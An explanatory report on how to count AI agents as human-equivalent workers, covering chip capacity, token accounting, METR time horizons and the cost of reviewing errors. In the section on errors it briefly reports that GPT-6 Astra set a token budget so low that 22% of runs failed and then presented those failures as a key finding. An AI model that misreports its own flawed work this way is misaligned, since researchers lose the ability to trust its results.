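In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) estimated that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity estimate combines data on chip sales with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which rates chips by how well they run models. The computing figure counts the 8-bit operations the same chips can perform. By mid-2026, a given amount of computing power could run almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

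Newer chips account for most of the difference. On AA-AgentPerf, the GB300 ran 41 times as many agents per chip as the older H200, which ran 1.4. Yet the GB300 has only about twice the H200's memory and 1.7 times its bandwidth, and chips of the GB300's generation do about 2.5 times as many operations a second.

Part of the explanation is probably the number of chips that work together. Eight H200s in one server have 1.1 terabytes of memory, and a model the size of Kimi K2.6 would fill 44% of it before the first copy started. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes, and the same model would fill 2.4% of it. In the rack, each reading of the parameters also serves many more copies.

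The size of the gap should be treated with some caution because it comes from one benchmark, AA-AgentPerf. Forkast reports that Artificial Analysis developed it with Nvidia, which sells chips and gains when customers replace old ones. Epoch AI also expects growth in agent capacity to slow from its recent pace. Still, the comparison shows that operations per second are a poor basis for counting copies, since an estimate that scaled the number of agents with raw computing power would have missed more than half of the year's growth.

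### How fast agents work in practice

Users of GPT-4 in 2023 typically got 20 tokens a second or fewer. Speeds had risen only modestly by May 2026, when Epoch AI's spot checks found about 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5, 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By Davidson's measure, these models write at three to six times the speed of human thought. The AI 2027 figure for early 2027, 230 tokens a second, is about four to eight times these speeds. That speed may still be possible, because providers choose how many customers share a rack and could run fewer copies at higher speeds.

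Benchmarks set similar speed requirements. NVIDIA reports AA-AgentPerf results with targets of 20 and 60 tokens a second for each agent. The number of agents a chip supports is meaningful only with a speed target, because a lower target lets more agents share the chip.

These speeds apply only while a model is writing. Agents also search files, run programs and wait for the results. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* explains that tool use causes pauses in a session, and that a request often cannot start until an earlier one has finished.

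Suppose a coding agent writes 1,000 tokens at 40 tokens a second, which takes 25 seconds, and then spends a minute running tests. Over the whole cycle it averages just under 12 tokens a second, barely more than Davidson's figure for a person. If faster chips doubled its writing speed, the cycle would fall from 85 seconds to 72.5, and the agent would work only 17% faster. To gain more, the company would have to speed up the tests.

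Pauses also affect how many agents fit on a chip. A waiting copy needs no arithmetic, so other copies can use the processors, but its cache still needs storage. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* notes that each step of a session repeats nearly all the text from earlier steps. The chips have to process that text again unless the cache is still in memory. The space available for caches therefore has a large effect on the cost of long sessions.

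Counts of simultaneous agents are hard to compare with counts of tokens because agents spend some of their time waiting for tools. AA-AgentPerf reproduces these delays, so its figure of 57.5 agents per chip includes agents that are waiting. Multiplying 1.9 billion agents by a writing speed would therefore overstate the number of tokens they produce. Epoch AI's estimate of token supply instead used SemiAnalysis test runs of separate, fixed-length requests. SemiAnalysis has since added a benchmark with recorded coding sessions, because real agents have long contexts and make many tool calls.

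An agent's speed relative to a person's also depends on the task. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, published in March 2026, estimates that 6.8 million agents could run at once, and that in writing code and documents they could match 68 million to 680 million people. On tasks that require clicking through ordinary desktop software, it finds agents no faster than people and sometimes slower. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, almost the same as the human rate of 72.4%. But agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as a person for the same task, and each step takes longer as the session goes on. For that kind of office work, 6.8 million agents would do the work of at most about 6.8 million people.

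## Is a token a stable measure of work?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that the number of tokens needed for the same job varies with how a model splits text, how long it reasons, which software runs it and how often it rereads earlier steps. A fixed rate for converting tokens into workers doesn't account for this variation.

### How models split text

A tokenizer is software that cuts text into tokens. Developers build their own tokenizers and sometimes change them between versions of a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it warned that the same input could take up to 1.35 times as many tokens as in Opus 4.6.

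Many users saw larger increases. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville compared more than a million requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter makes its own count, one token for every four ordinary characters, which stays the same when a developer changes its tokenizer. Relative to that count, Opus 4.7 used 32% to 45% more tokens than Opus 4.6. The requests to the two models contained different text, which could explain some of the gap. But Summerville also cites a direct test by the programmer Simon Willison, which found an increase of about 46% on system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model.

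An estimator who still counted 30,000 tokens as an hour of human work would therefore have credited Opus 4.7 with about a third more workers for reading the same long documents. The error varies by language. According to daily.dev's summary of tests with material from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the token count rose by 29% to 47% for English and code but only 1% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Even OpenRouter's count depends on the language, because it treats every character outside the basic English set as a full token. It counts a twelve-letter Russian word as twelve tokens and an English word of the same length as three.

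### Longer reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' reasoning from users but charge for it as output, according to *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026). In one set of coding-agent runs in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), reasoning made up 8.7 million of the 25.1 million tokens generated, so counting only the visible output would have reduced the number of human-equivalent workers by about a third.

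Users can also set how much reasoning many models do. *Energy Use of AI Inference* considers a case in which longer reasoning multiplies the tokens in a typical query by 15. If tokens were converted to human work at a fixed rate, the same query would then count as 15 times as much work, even if the answer were the same.

Using more tokens often leaves the result unchanged. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. The success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly.

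### Differences between models and between runs

Across a model's four runs on the same problem, the highest token count was on average about twice the lowest. The largest difference on a single problem was 30-fold. Differences between models were more consistent. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models ranked much the same by token use on the 230 problems that all eight solved, so the differences weren't simply due to some models attempting harder problems.

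The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them could solve. The increase was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi K2. A worker count based on tokens would therefore credit these models with more work when they failed.

Bai and colleagues also compared token use with experts' estimates of how long a developer would need for each problem. The two were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings. About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour. A single rate of tokens per human-hour might still work as an average over many tasks, but it would be unreliable for any one task.

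Later models show no simple relationship between tokens and tasks solved either. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) tested agents on 119 programming tasks from scientific software. Claude Opus 5 solved 48% with a moderate number of tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro took in more text and solved 42%, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 40% with much shorter outputs.

Token use also doesn't consistently rise or fall as models improve, so an estimator can't correct for the changes by assuming a trend. The investor Tunguz reports that Claude Opus 4.5 reached the same outcome as Sonnet with 76% fewer tokens. But at the software company JetBrains, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of code changes in weeks when they worked with a newly released model.

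Token use also depends on the harness, the software around the model that determines which tools an agent has and what text the model sees at each step. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) compared several combinations of model and harness on one workload. Their results were nearly equal, but the input tokens they processed ranged from 294,000 to 3.75 million, almost a 13-fold difference.

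### Why agents read so much more than they write

An agent's input grows quickly because each step repeats the conversation so far. If every step adds the same amount of text, the total input is:

**total input = tokens added per step × steps × (steps + 1) ÷ 2**

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, including 400 that the model writes. If the model processes the whole conversation again at each step, it processes 2.55 million input tokens in total and writes only 20,000. With 100 steps, the input rises to 10.1 million tokens. Splitting those 100 steps into two sessions of 50 would cut it to 5.1 million, so the same steps would count as about half as much "work".

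Providers charge much less for cached text, but caching doesn't reduce the number of tokens processed, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out.

Real agents reread even more than the one in this example. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports that over the eight days of agent work that went into the study itself, the agent processed 1.66 billion input tokens and wrote 3.8 million, a ratio of 437 to 1. The cache supplied 97% of the input. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) found 15.31 billion input tokens and 20.2 million output tokens in a company's records of Claude Opus, or about 760 to 1. Rereading also grows as a session goes on. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), the average cached text per turn rose from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last.

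These ratios make industry totals hard to interpret. With eight tokens read for each one written, the estimated 440 trillion tokens a day convert to about 200 million workers at the speed of human thought. If all of that traffic came from agents that read 300 tokens for each one they wrote, the output would be about 1.5 trillion tokens and the workforce about 6 million. The true mix lies between these two cases and is changing. OpenRouter attributed 7.3 trillion tokens to agents and 1.4 trillion to people (Downing, 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*).

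Counting only new text would exclude most of the rereading, but harnesses record cached text differently. OpenAI's Codex includes it in the input count, while another agent, opencode, leaves it out. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, uncached input ranged from 22 to 163,236 tokens, and the configurations ranked differently by this measure than by total input.

A cache can also fail. *Identical Runs, Different Results* found that, on one service, Codex got 92% to 98% of its input from the cache, while Claude Code got only 2% to 11%. A count of uncached tokens would have included most of the text that Claude Code reread as if it were new.

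### How many tokens make a workday?

Confusion between kinds of token also affects a disagreement about how many tokens an agent needs to do a day of human work. In a 2026 model of AI's energy demand, the assumed range was 40 million to 1.3 billion tokens, at about $5 per million. A commenter replied with an estimate of 7 million to 30 million, based on actual spending records.

The records came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the chip industry. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) compared the firm's spending on tokens for jobs such as building financial models with what the same work would have cost in wages. The commenter read the figures as roughly $7 to $30 for eight hours of an analyst's work with Claude Opus 4.7. At the paper's estimated average price of $0.99 per million tokens of all kinds, that is roughly 7 to 30 million tokens.

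That range therefore includes cached input, which made up most of the total. The firm's use of Claude Code had an input-to-output ratio of about 300 to 1. If the analysts' jobs had a similar ratio, a day's work took 23,000 to 100,000 output tokens.

| Estimate | Tokens per workday | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, speed of thought | 240,000 | A person's thoughts, expressed as tokens |
| Epoch AI, software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | Tokens GPT-5 uses on eight one-hour tasks |
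| Energy model, original version | 40 million to 1.3 billion | All tokens in one total, with no allowance for caching |
| Spending records | 7 million to 30 million | All tokens, mostly cached input |
| Spending records, output only | 23,000 to 100,000 | Written tokens, at 300 to 1 |

The output from a full day of analyst work would count as 10% to 40% of a day if converted to time at Epoch AI's thinking rate.

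The energy model's author acknowledged overlooking cached tokens. This explains why the assumed price was too high, but not why the token count was too high, since leaving out cached tokens would lower the total. Harder tasks probably explain more of the gap. The author pointed to a project to build a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, and to METR's software tests. The METR figures are the number of tokens an agent was allowed to use, which can be more than it needed. After the exchange, the author cut the central estimate from about 140 million tokens per workday to about 12 million, but kept a wide range for harder work.

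Some published figures count the tokens a person's agents use, regardless of what the agents achieve. Nishball and colleagues report just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month at SemiAnalysis, or about 230 million per workday. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, an employee of the payments company Stripe reports using 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks with Claude Code, or about 80 million per workday. At 7 to 30 million tokens per analyst workday, SemiAnalysis's 230 million would give every employee the help of 8 to 33 extra analysts, but only if all those tokens went into work as productive as the examples the firm chose to publish.

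### What happens when a model becomes more efficient

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 program repairs a day, each of which would take an engineer one hour. Its current model writes 300,000 tokens per repair. It then switches to a model that makes equally good repairs with half as many tokens. The table counts 240,000 tokens as one workday, following Epoch AI's thinking rate.

| | Repairs per day | Tokens written per day | "Workers" by tokens | Engineers needed for the same repairs |
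|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10,000 | 3 billion | 12,500 | 1,250 |
| New model, same work | 10,000 | 1.5 billion | 6,250 | 1,250 |
| New model, same number of tokens | 20,000 | 3 billion | 12,500 | 2,500 |

The switch appears to eliminate 6,250 workers, although the company gets the same repairs. If it uses the saved tokens to make twice as many repairs, the token count shows no gain.

A rate based on tasks avoids this error only if someone measures it again for each model. An engineer-hour of work takes the old model 300,000 tokens and the new one 150,000, so applying the old rate to the new model's output would give 625 workers instead of 1,250. Epoch AI's task-based rate came from GPT-5, so applying it to the output of a 2026 model could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

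### When employers reward token use

In 2026, several large companies encouraged staff to use more tokens or ranked them by how many they used, and employees began to inflate their counts, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing". At Meta, an employee built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to be the top user, and Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets, according to Agarwal and colleagues. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that they were tokenmaxxing so that they wouldn't be seen as using too few tokens.

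Amazon employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Amazon closed the leaderboard in May. The Miami Herald reports that the replacement measures AI-assisted code that the company puts into use. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* describes new spending limits at Microsoft.

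Any measure that becomes a target can be gamed, but the JetBrains study suggests that tokens were a poor measure of output even without a target. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers for five weeks at a company that set no token target. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits (recorded changes to the code), users at the 90th percentile used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, the number of commits was only about 10% higher, but a fixed conversion rate would have counted twice as many human-equivalent workers.

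Commit counts leave out a good deal of useful work, which weakens the comparison. In a separate survey at the company, technical staff reported using coding agents for something other than coding, such as research or planning, in 89% of their evaluations. Correcting for noise in the commit counts strengthened their relationship with tokens, but the relationship remained far from proportional. The study also shows only an association, since engineers chose how much to use the agents.

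Amazon hasn't abandoned usage figures altogether. The memo that called token counts "deeply flawed" also said that such metrics "correlate well with the outputs that matter", according to Osmonbekov. Both statements can be true. At JetBrains, someone who used twice as many tokens as a colleague produced only about 8% more commits.

### What token counts are good for

Companies keep counting tokens because the alternatives are slow. A provider records every token as the model processes it, and the customer can see the total at once. Finding out whether a report the model wrote was useful may take weeks and requires someone to judge it.

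Token totals are fairly dependable for budgeting. Agarwal and colleagues found that five-week totals ranked engineers consistently, with an estimated reliability of 0.87 out of 1, and they recommend using token counts for resource accounting at most. But a lower count doesn't always mean a lower bill. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), which they cite, reports an experiment in which removing 38% of the text returned by an agent's tools raised the cost by 7%, because the agent took extra steps to recover what was missing.

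Weighting tokens by price reflects resource use better. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) counts a cached token as 1, a fresh input token as 2 and an output token as 12, following the list prices of GPT-5.4. Its six experimental runs processed about 186 million tokens in total, of which only 13 million were new. The weights give the new tokens a larger share of the total, but they would change with the provider's prices.

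Tokens are most useful for measuring the load on hardware when the model and the workload stay the same. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes a benchmark built from 393 Claude Code sessions, with a median of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens per request. It replaces the original text with filler of the same length and replays the requests with their original timing, so engineers can compare how quickly different chips handle the same traffic. SemiAnalysis warns that the results can't be used to judge a model's quality, since the filler contains no real work.

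## Can AI output be counted in the hours a person would have needed?

A count based on human task time measures an AI system's output as the hours a person would have needed for the tasks the system completes. The hard part is estimating those hours. An estimator can pay people to do the task, ask an expert, or have a language model guess from a record of the work, and METR has done all three.

### METR's time horizon

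METR uses human task time to measure how difficult a task is. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR writes self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the models, and averages the times of those who succeed.
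3. The model attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time.

The formula that METR (2026) gives for the horizons corresponds to this curve:

**success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)**

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

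The LessWrong user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two values imply a β of about 0.81, which determines the rest of the curve. The last column multiplies each task's length by the success rate.

| Human task time | Predicted success of GPT-5 | Hours credited per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 90% | 0.14 |
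| 25 minutes | 80% | 0.33 |
| 1 hour | 66% | 0.66 |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 1.14 |
| 8 hours | 26% | 2.1 |

These rates are averages over varied tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve also has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. METR (2026) notes that a model can end up with a shorter 80% horizon by getting better at tasks it usually fails. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, the time a task takes a human hardly predicted how difficult it was for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than raising it from 30 minutes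 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The latest values and their limits

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. METR's most recent results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

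Estimates have become less precise as the horizon has lengthened. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to separate the strongest models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took contractors 8 hours or less, and that even the expanded suite was nearly saturated. Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than those for short ones. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

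The November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update also includes more open-ended work, on which the models did worse. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful.

Horizons of months or years would be hard to interpret even if there were enough tasks to measure them. Most projects of that length require people to work together, while the tasks METR used through early 2026 were self-contained and involved no interaction with a person. METR acknowledges that those tasks can't show whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need regular feedback from a manager.

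### What a horizon of N hours doesn't mean

A horizon of 40 hours doesn't mean that a model runs for 40 hours or produces 40 hours of work in a session. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person.

The horizon doesn't limit total output either. On the curve above, GPT-5 would complete about 660 of 1,000 separate one-hour tasks and be credited with 660 hours, despite its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. With enough copies running at once, it could do this in an afternoon. METR regards this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. METR uses "long task" for work that people can't easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another problem.

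A model with a 40-hour horizon can't replace a worker for a week, because it would fail about half of the week-long tasks in METR's suite, and some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. Doubling the horizon doesn't halve the human labor that remains, since the remaining failures tend to be more complicated. Horizons also vary widely by type of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

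The last column of the table gives another reason to separate difficulty from output. Among the lengths shown, GPT-5 earns the most credit per attempt on 8-hour tasks, although it fails about three quarters of them. A manager maximizing credited hours would therefore assign the model work it usually can't do, because nothing is deducted for the losses those failures cause.

### Which person, and which attempts?

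METR's test-takers average about five years of relevant experience but start each task knowing little or nothing about the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says its times probably overstate what an expert would need in their own job. As in the earlier example of program repairs, using a newcomer's time credits the AI system with more hours for the same work.

Test-takers may also work more slowly than people with more at stake. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different kind of horizon, based on where a model's results intersect those of METR's test-takers. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 444 billion minutes on the existing human data, but only 36 minutes if well-motivated people were assumed to do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The post warns against taking the larger figure seriously and concludes that METR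 needs better human data.

The method of averaging matters less, but it is easy to get wrong when adding up hours. METR uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to slow attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. METR estimates that ordinary averages would raise its human times by about 25%. The geometric mean is reasonable for a scale of difficulty, but a count of labor should use the ordinary average, because an employer who assigned 100 such tasks would pay for the slow attempts in full.

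METR also leaves out the time of people who failed, because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for these failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Employers pay for failed attempts too, so an estimate that subtracts the agent's failures but ignores the engineer's overstates the engineer's productivity.

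Typically about four people try each METR task. For 29% of the tasks, all their times were missing or invalid, so METR used an expert's value instead.

ErnestScribbler also tested what would happen if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A constant error multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the trend. It does affect a worker count, because if the human times are 2.3 times too long, the AI system appears to do the work of 2.3 times as many people as it really does. The trend would also be wrong if the error grew with task length, which is possible because most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts.

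### Estimates from transcripts

For most work that people give to AI, no one has timed a person doing the same task without it. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) therefore used Claude to estimate, for each of 100,000 conversations, how long a competent professional would have needed without AI and how long the user spent on the task with it. The estimates averaged about 90 minutes per task without AI and implied a time saving of about 80%.

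Claude was prompted to assume that the professional had "all relevant context and background information", while METR's test-takers had very little of it. The two studies' hours are therefore different units, and adding them together would be a mistake.

Anthropic checked the estimates in two ways. Rewording the prompt made little difference, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions on a logarithmic scale. That shows consistency, which isn't the same as accuracy. The other test used 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded both an estimate and the actual time:

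| Source of the estimate | Rank correlation with actual times | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic calls Claude's estimates "only slightly worse" than the developers'. That is fair for how well they rank the tasks by length, but on a logarithmic scale, the developers' estimates explain about 45% of the variation in actual times and Claude's explain about 21%. Claude had only a title and a description, while the developers knew the program.

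For a count of hours, bias in the estimates matters more than their correlation with the true times. Estimates that were all double the true times would correlate perfectly and still produce twice as many workers. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate, especially on short tasks, but underestimated long ones, so the error in the total for a large collection of conversations depends on the mix of short and long tasks. The 80% saving is also probably too high, since it can leave out work that users do after the conversation ends. Anthropic notes that randomized trials have mostly found smaller savings, from 56% down to 14%, and in one case a loss.

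METR (2026) applied a similar method to 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical employees produced with Claude Code in January 2026. GPT-4o shortened the transcripts, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the context would have needed to produce the successful output. METR instructed GPT-5 to give no credit for rejected or abandoned work, or for time spent setting up agents.

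METR measured the time employees spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. This avoids counting the same ten minutes twice when someone runs several agents. But half an hour spent reading code without typing adds nothing to the total, which makes the time savings look larger.

The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The employee with the highest estimate kept an average of at least 2.3 main agents running at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. METR treats the results as a soft upper limit on the true productivity gain. When it asked several employees how much faster they had worked, each gave a figure lower than their estimated speedup.

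METR tested GPT-5's estimates by comparing them with 34 made by staff. The two sets typically differed by a factor of two to three, and GPT-5's estimates were usually higher. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83. This isn't comparable with the 0.46 in Anthropic's test, because METR checked the model against people's estimates and Anthropic checked it against recorded times.

Even an accurate speedup estimate applies only to the work people give to the agent. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings. The day's output would have taken 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours without assistance, so the overall speedup is 20 / 8 = 2.5.

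### Work that nobody would otherwise have done

People also use AI for tasks they would have skipped without it. METR cites an internal survey at Anthropic in which such tasks made up 27% of the work done with Claude. In METR's own sample, one employee judged that 3.5 of 8 sets of code changes would not have existed without AI. Those 3.5 sets accounted for about 47% of the time the employee estimated all 8 would have taken by hand.

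Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks in a week, each of which would take an engineer one hour. Without the agent, the company would have done only 30 of them. Its staff spend 12 minutes on each task, in line with the 80% saving in Anthropic's study.

| What the company counts | Calculation | Hours | "Workers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human task time of everything completed | 100 × 1 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Value of the work, if each extra task is worth half an hour | 30 × 1 + 70 × 0.5 | 65 | 1.6 |
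| Labor the company would otherwise have used | 30 × 1 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Reduction in staff hours | 30 − 100 × 0.2 | 10 | 0.25 |

The first line correctly measures the 100 hours an engineer would need to produce the same output by hand. But the company would never have paid for 70 of those hours. Without the agent, it would have spent 30 hours on these tasks, and it now spends 20. Dividing 100 hours by 20 hours of staff time gives a fivefold speedup. If the extra tasks are worth half an hour each, the gain is 3.25-fold, and if they are worthless, it is 1.5-fold.

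The half-hour is a guess. A company that skips a task because it isn't worth an hour of an engineer's time must value it at less than an hour. But tasks also go undone because nobody on the staff has the skill, or because hiring takes months. Extra tasks like these could be worth more than an hour each, and counting only the 30 planned tasks would leave out some of the most valuable things the agent did.

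The limited evidence suggests that more of the AI's hours replace human work than this example assumes. If the share from Anthropic's survey applied to these 100 hours, about 73 of them would replace work that people would have done anyway, and with the share from METR's sample, about 53 would. The survey covered one AI company's own staff and the sample covered eight sets of changes by one person, so neither share can safely be used to correct other employers' figures.

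Randomized trials could avoid some of this guesswork, but they have become harder to run. In METR's recent trial, some developers declined to take part, or kept tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up the work. Others worked on several tasks at once with different agents, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

One alternative is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because the task was fixed, participants couldn't raise the figure by taking on extra work of little value. But the pilot had no group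 working without AI, so the result doesn't show how many hours of unassisted labor either model replaced.

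## How much do errors and human review take off the total?

An AI system that attempts a four-hour task saves less than four hours if someone has to check the result and redo the task when the result is wrong. The saving depends mainly on how often the system succeeds and how long the checking takes.

### A formula for one task

Suppose a task takes a person h hours. An AI system succeeds at it with probability p, a reviewer spends r hours checking the attempt, and a person does the whole task again after a failure. Without AI, the task costs h hours. With AI, it costs r hours every time, plus another h hours in the share of cases that fail, which is 1 − p. The saving is the difference:

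**hours saved = h − [r + (1 − p) × h] = p × h − r**

If an AI succeeds at a four-hour task 50% of the time and each attempt takes one hour to review, it saves an average of one hour. With a 90% success rate and a 15-minute review, it saves 3.35 hours. Counting attempted work would give four hours in both cases.

The results are quality-adjusted hours. In the earlier program-repair example, each attempt saved 0.6 × 1 − 0.25 = 0.35 hours, so 84,000 attempts a week came to only 735 workers.

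Using AI takes more time than it saves whenever p is smaller than r ÷ h. If a four-hour task takes one hour to check, the system must succeed on more than a quarter of such tasks to save time. Time spent writing instructions also counts toward r. The formula gives an hour of review the same weight as an hour of the work it replaces. If the reviewers are senior staff whose time costs twice as much, the one-hour saving in the first example disappears.

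### Retries, repairs and missed errors

Instead of redoing a failed task, a person can ask the system to try again. If attempts succeed or fail independently and the reviewer checks each one, allowing up to n attempts gives:

**hours saved = (p × h − r) × [1 − (1 − p)^n] ÷ p**

In the 50% example, a second attempt raises the saving from 1 hour to 1.5 hours, and unlimited attempts raise it to 2 hours. In the 90% example, unlimited attempts add only 22 minutes. If a single attempt loses time on average, retrying increases the loss.

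Attempts often aren't independent, as GPT-5's repeated failures on some of METR's tasks showed. If a system with a 50% success rate always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half, a second attempt adds review time without completing anything, and the saving falls from an hour to half an hour.

A person can also repair the failed attempt. If repairs take c hours, the saving is h − r − (1 − p) × c. In the 50% example, two-hour repairs double the saving to two hours, while six-hour repairs eliminate it. Someone who knew that a repair would take six hours would start again, but they may not find out until they are well into the repair.

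Reviewers also miss errors. Let m be the share of failures they miss, and L the total hours that each missed failure eventually costs, including redoing the task:

**hours saved = p × h − r − (1 − p) × m × (L − h)**

If reviewers in the 90% example miss a fifth of the failures, one task in 50 goes wrong without anyone noticing. If each missed failure adds 100 hours of work, the average saving per task falls from 3.35 hours to 1.43. Above about 170 hours per missed failure, the company would do better without the system, even though it is still 90% accurate.

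Average accuracy is a poor measure of the harm errors do, because a reviewer loses only a minute to a file that won't open but can miss a plausible false result. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment, it set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

### Why reliability matters more on longer tasks

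The next table applies the formula to METR's success curve for GPT-5, assuming that reviewing a task takes a quarter of the time a person would need to do it.

| Human task time | Success rate | Hours credited before review | Review hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 66% | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4 hours | 39% | 1.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
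| 8 hours | 26% | 2.1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 16 hours | 17% | 2.7 | 4 | −1.3 |

Before review, the longest tasks earn the most credit. After review, the best length is about three hours, and 16-hour tasks lose time.

Small differences in reliability also add up over a long task. If any mistake ruins the result, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 40-step project 67% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds only 13% of the time. Agents that notice and correct their own mistakes do better.

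### METR's trials with experienced developers

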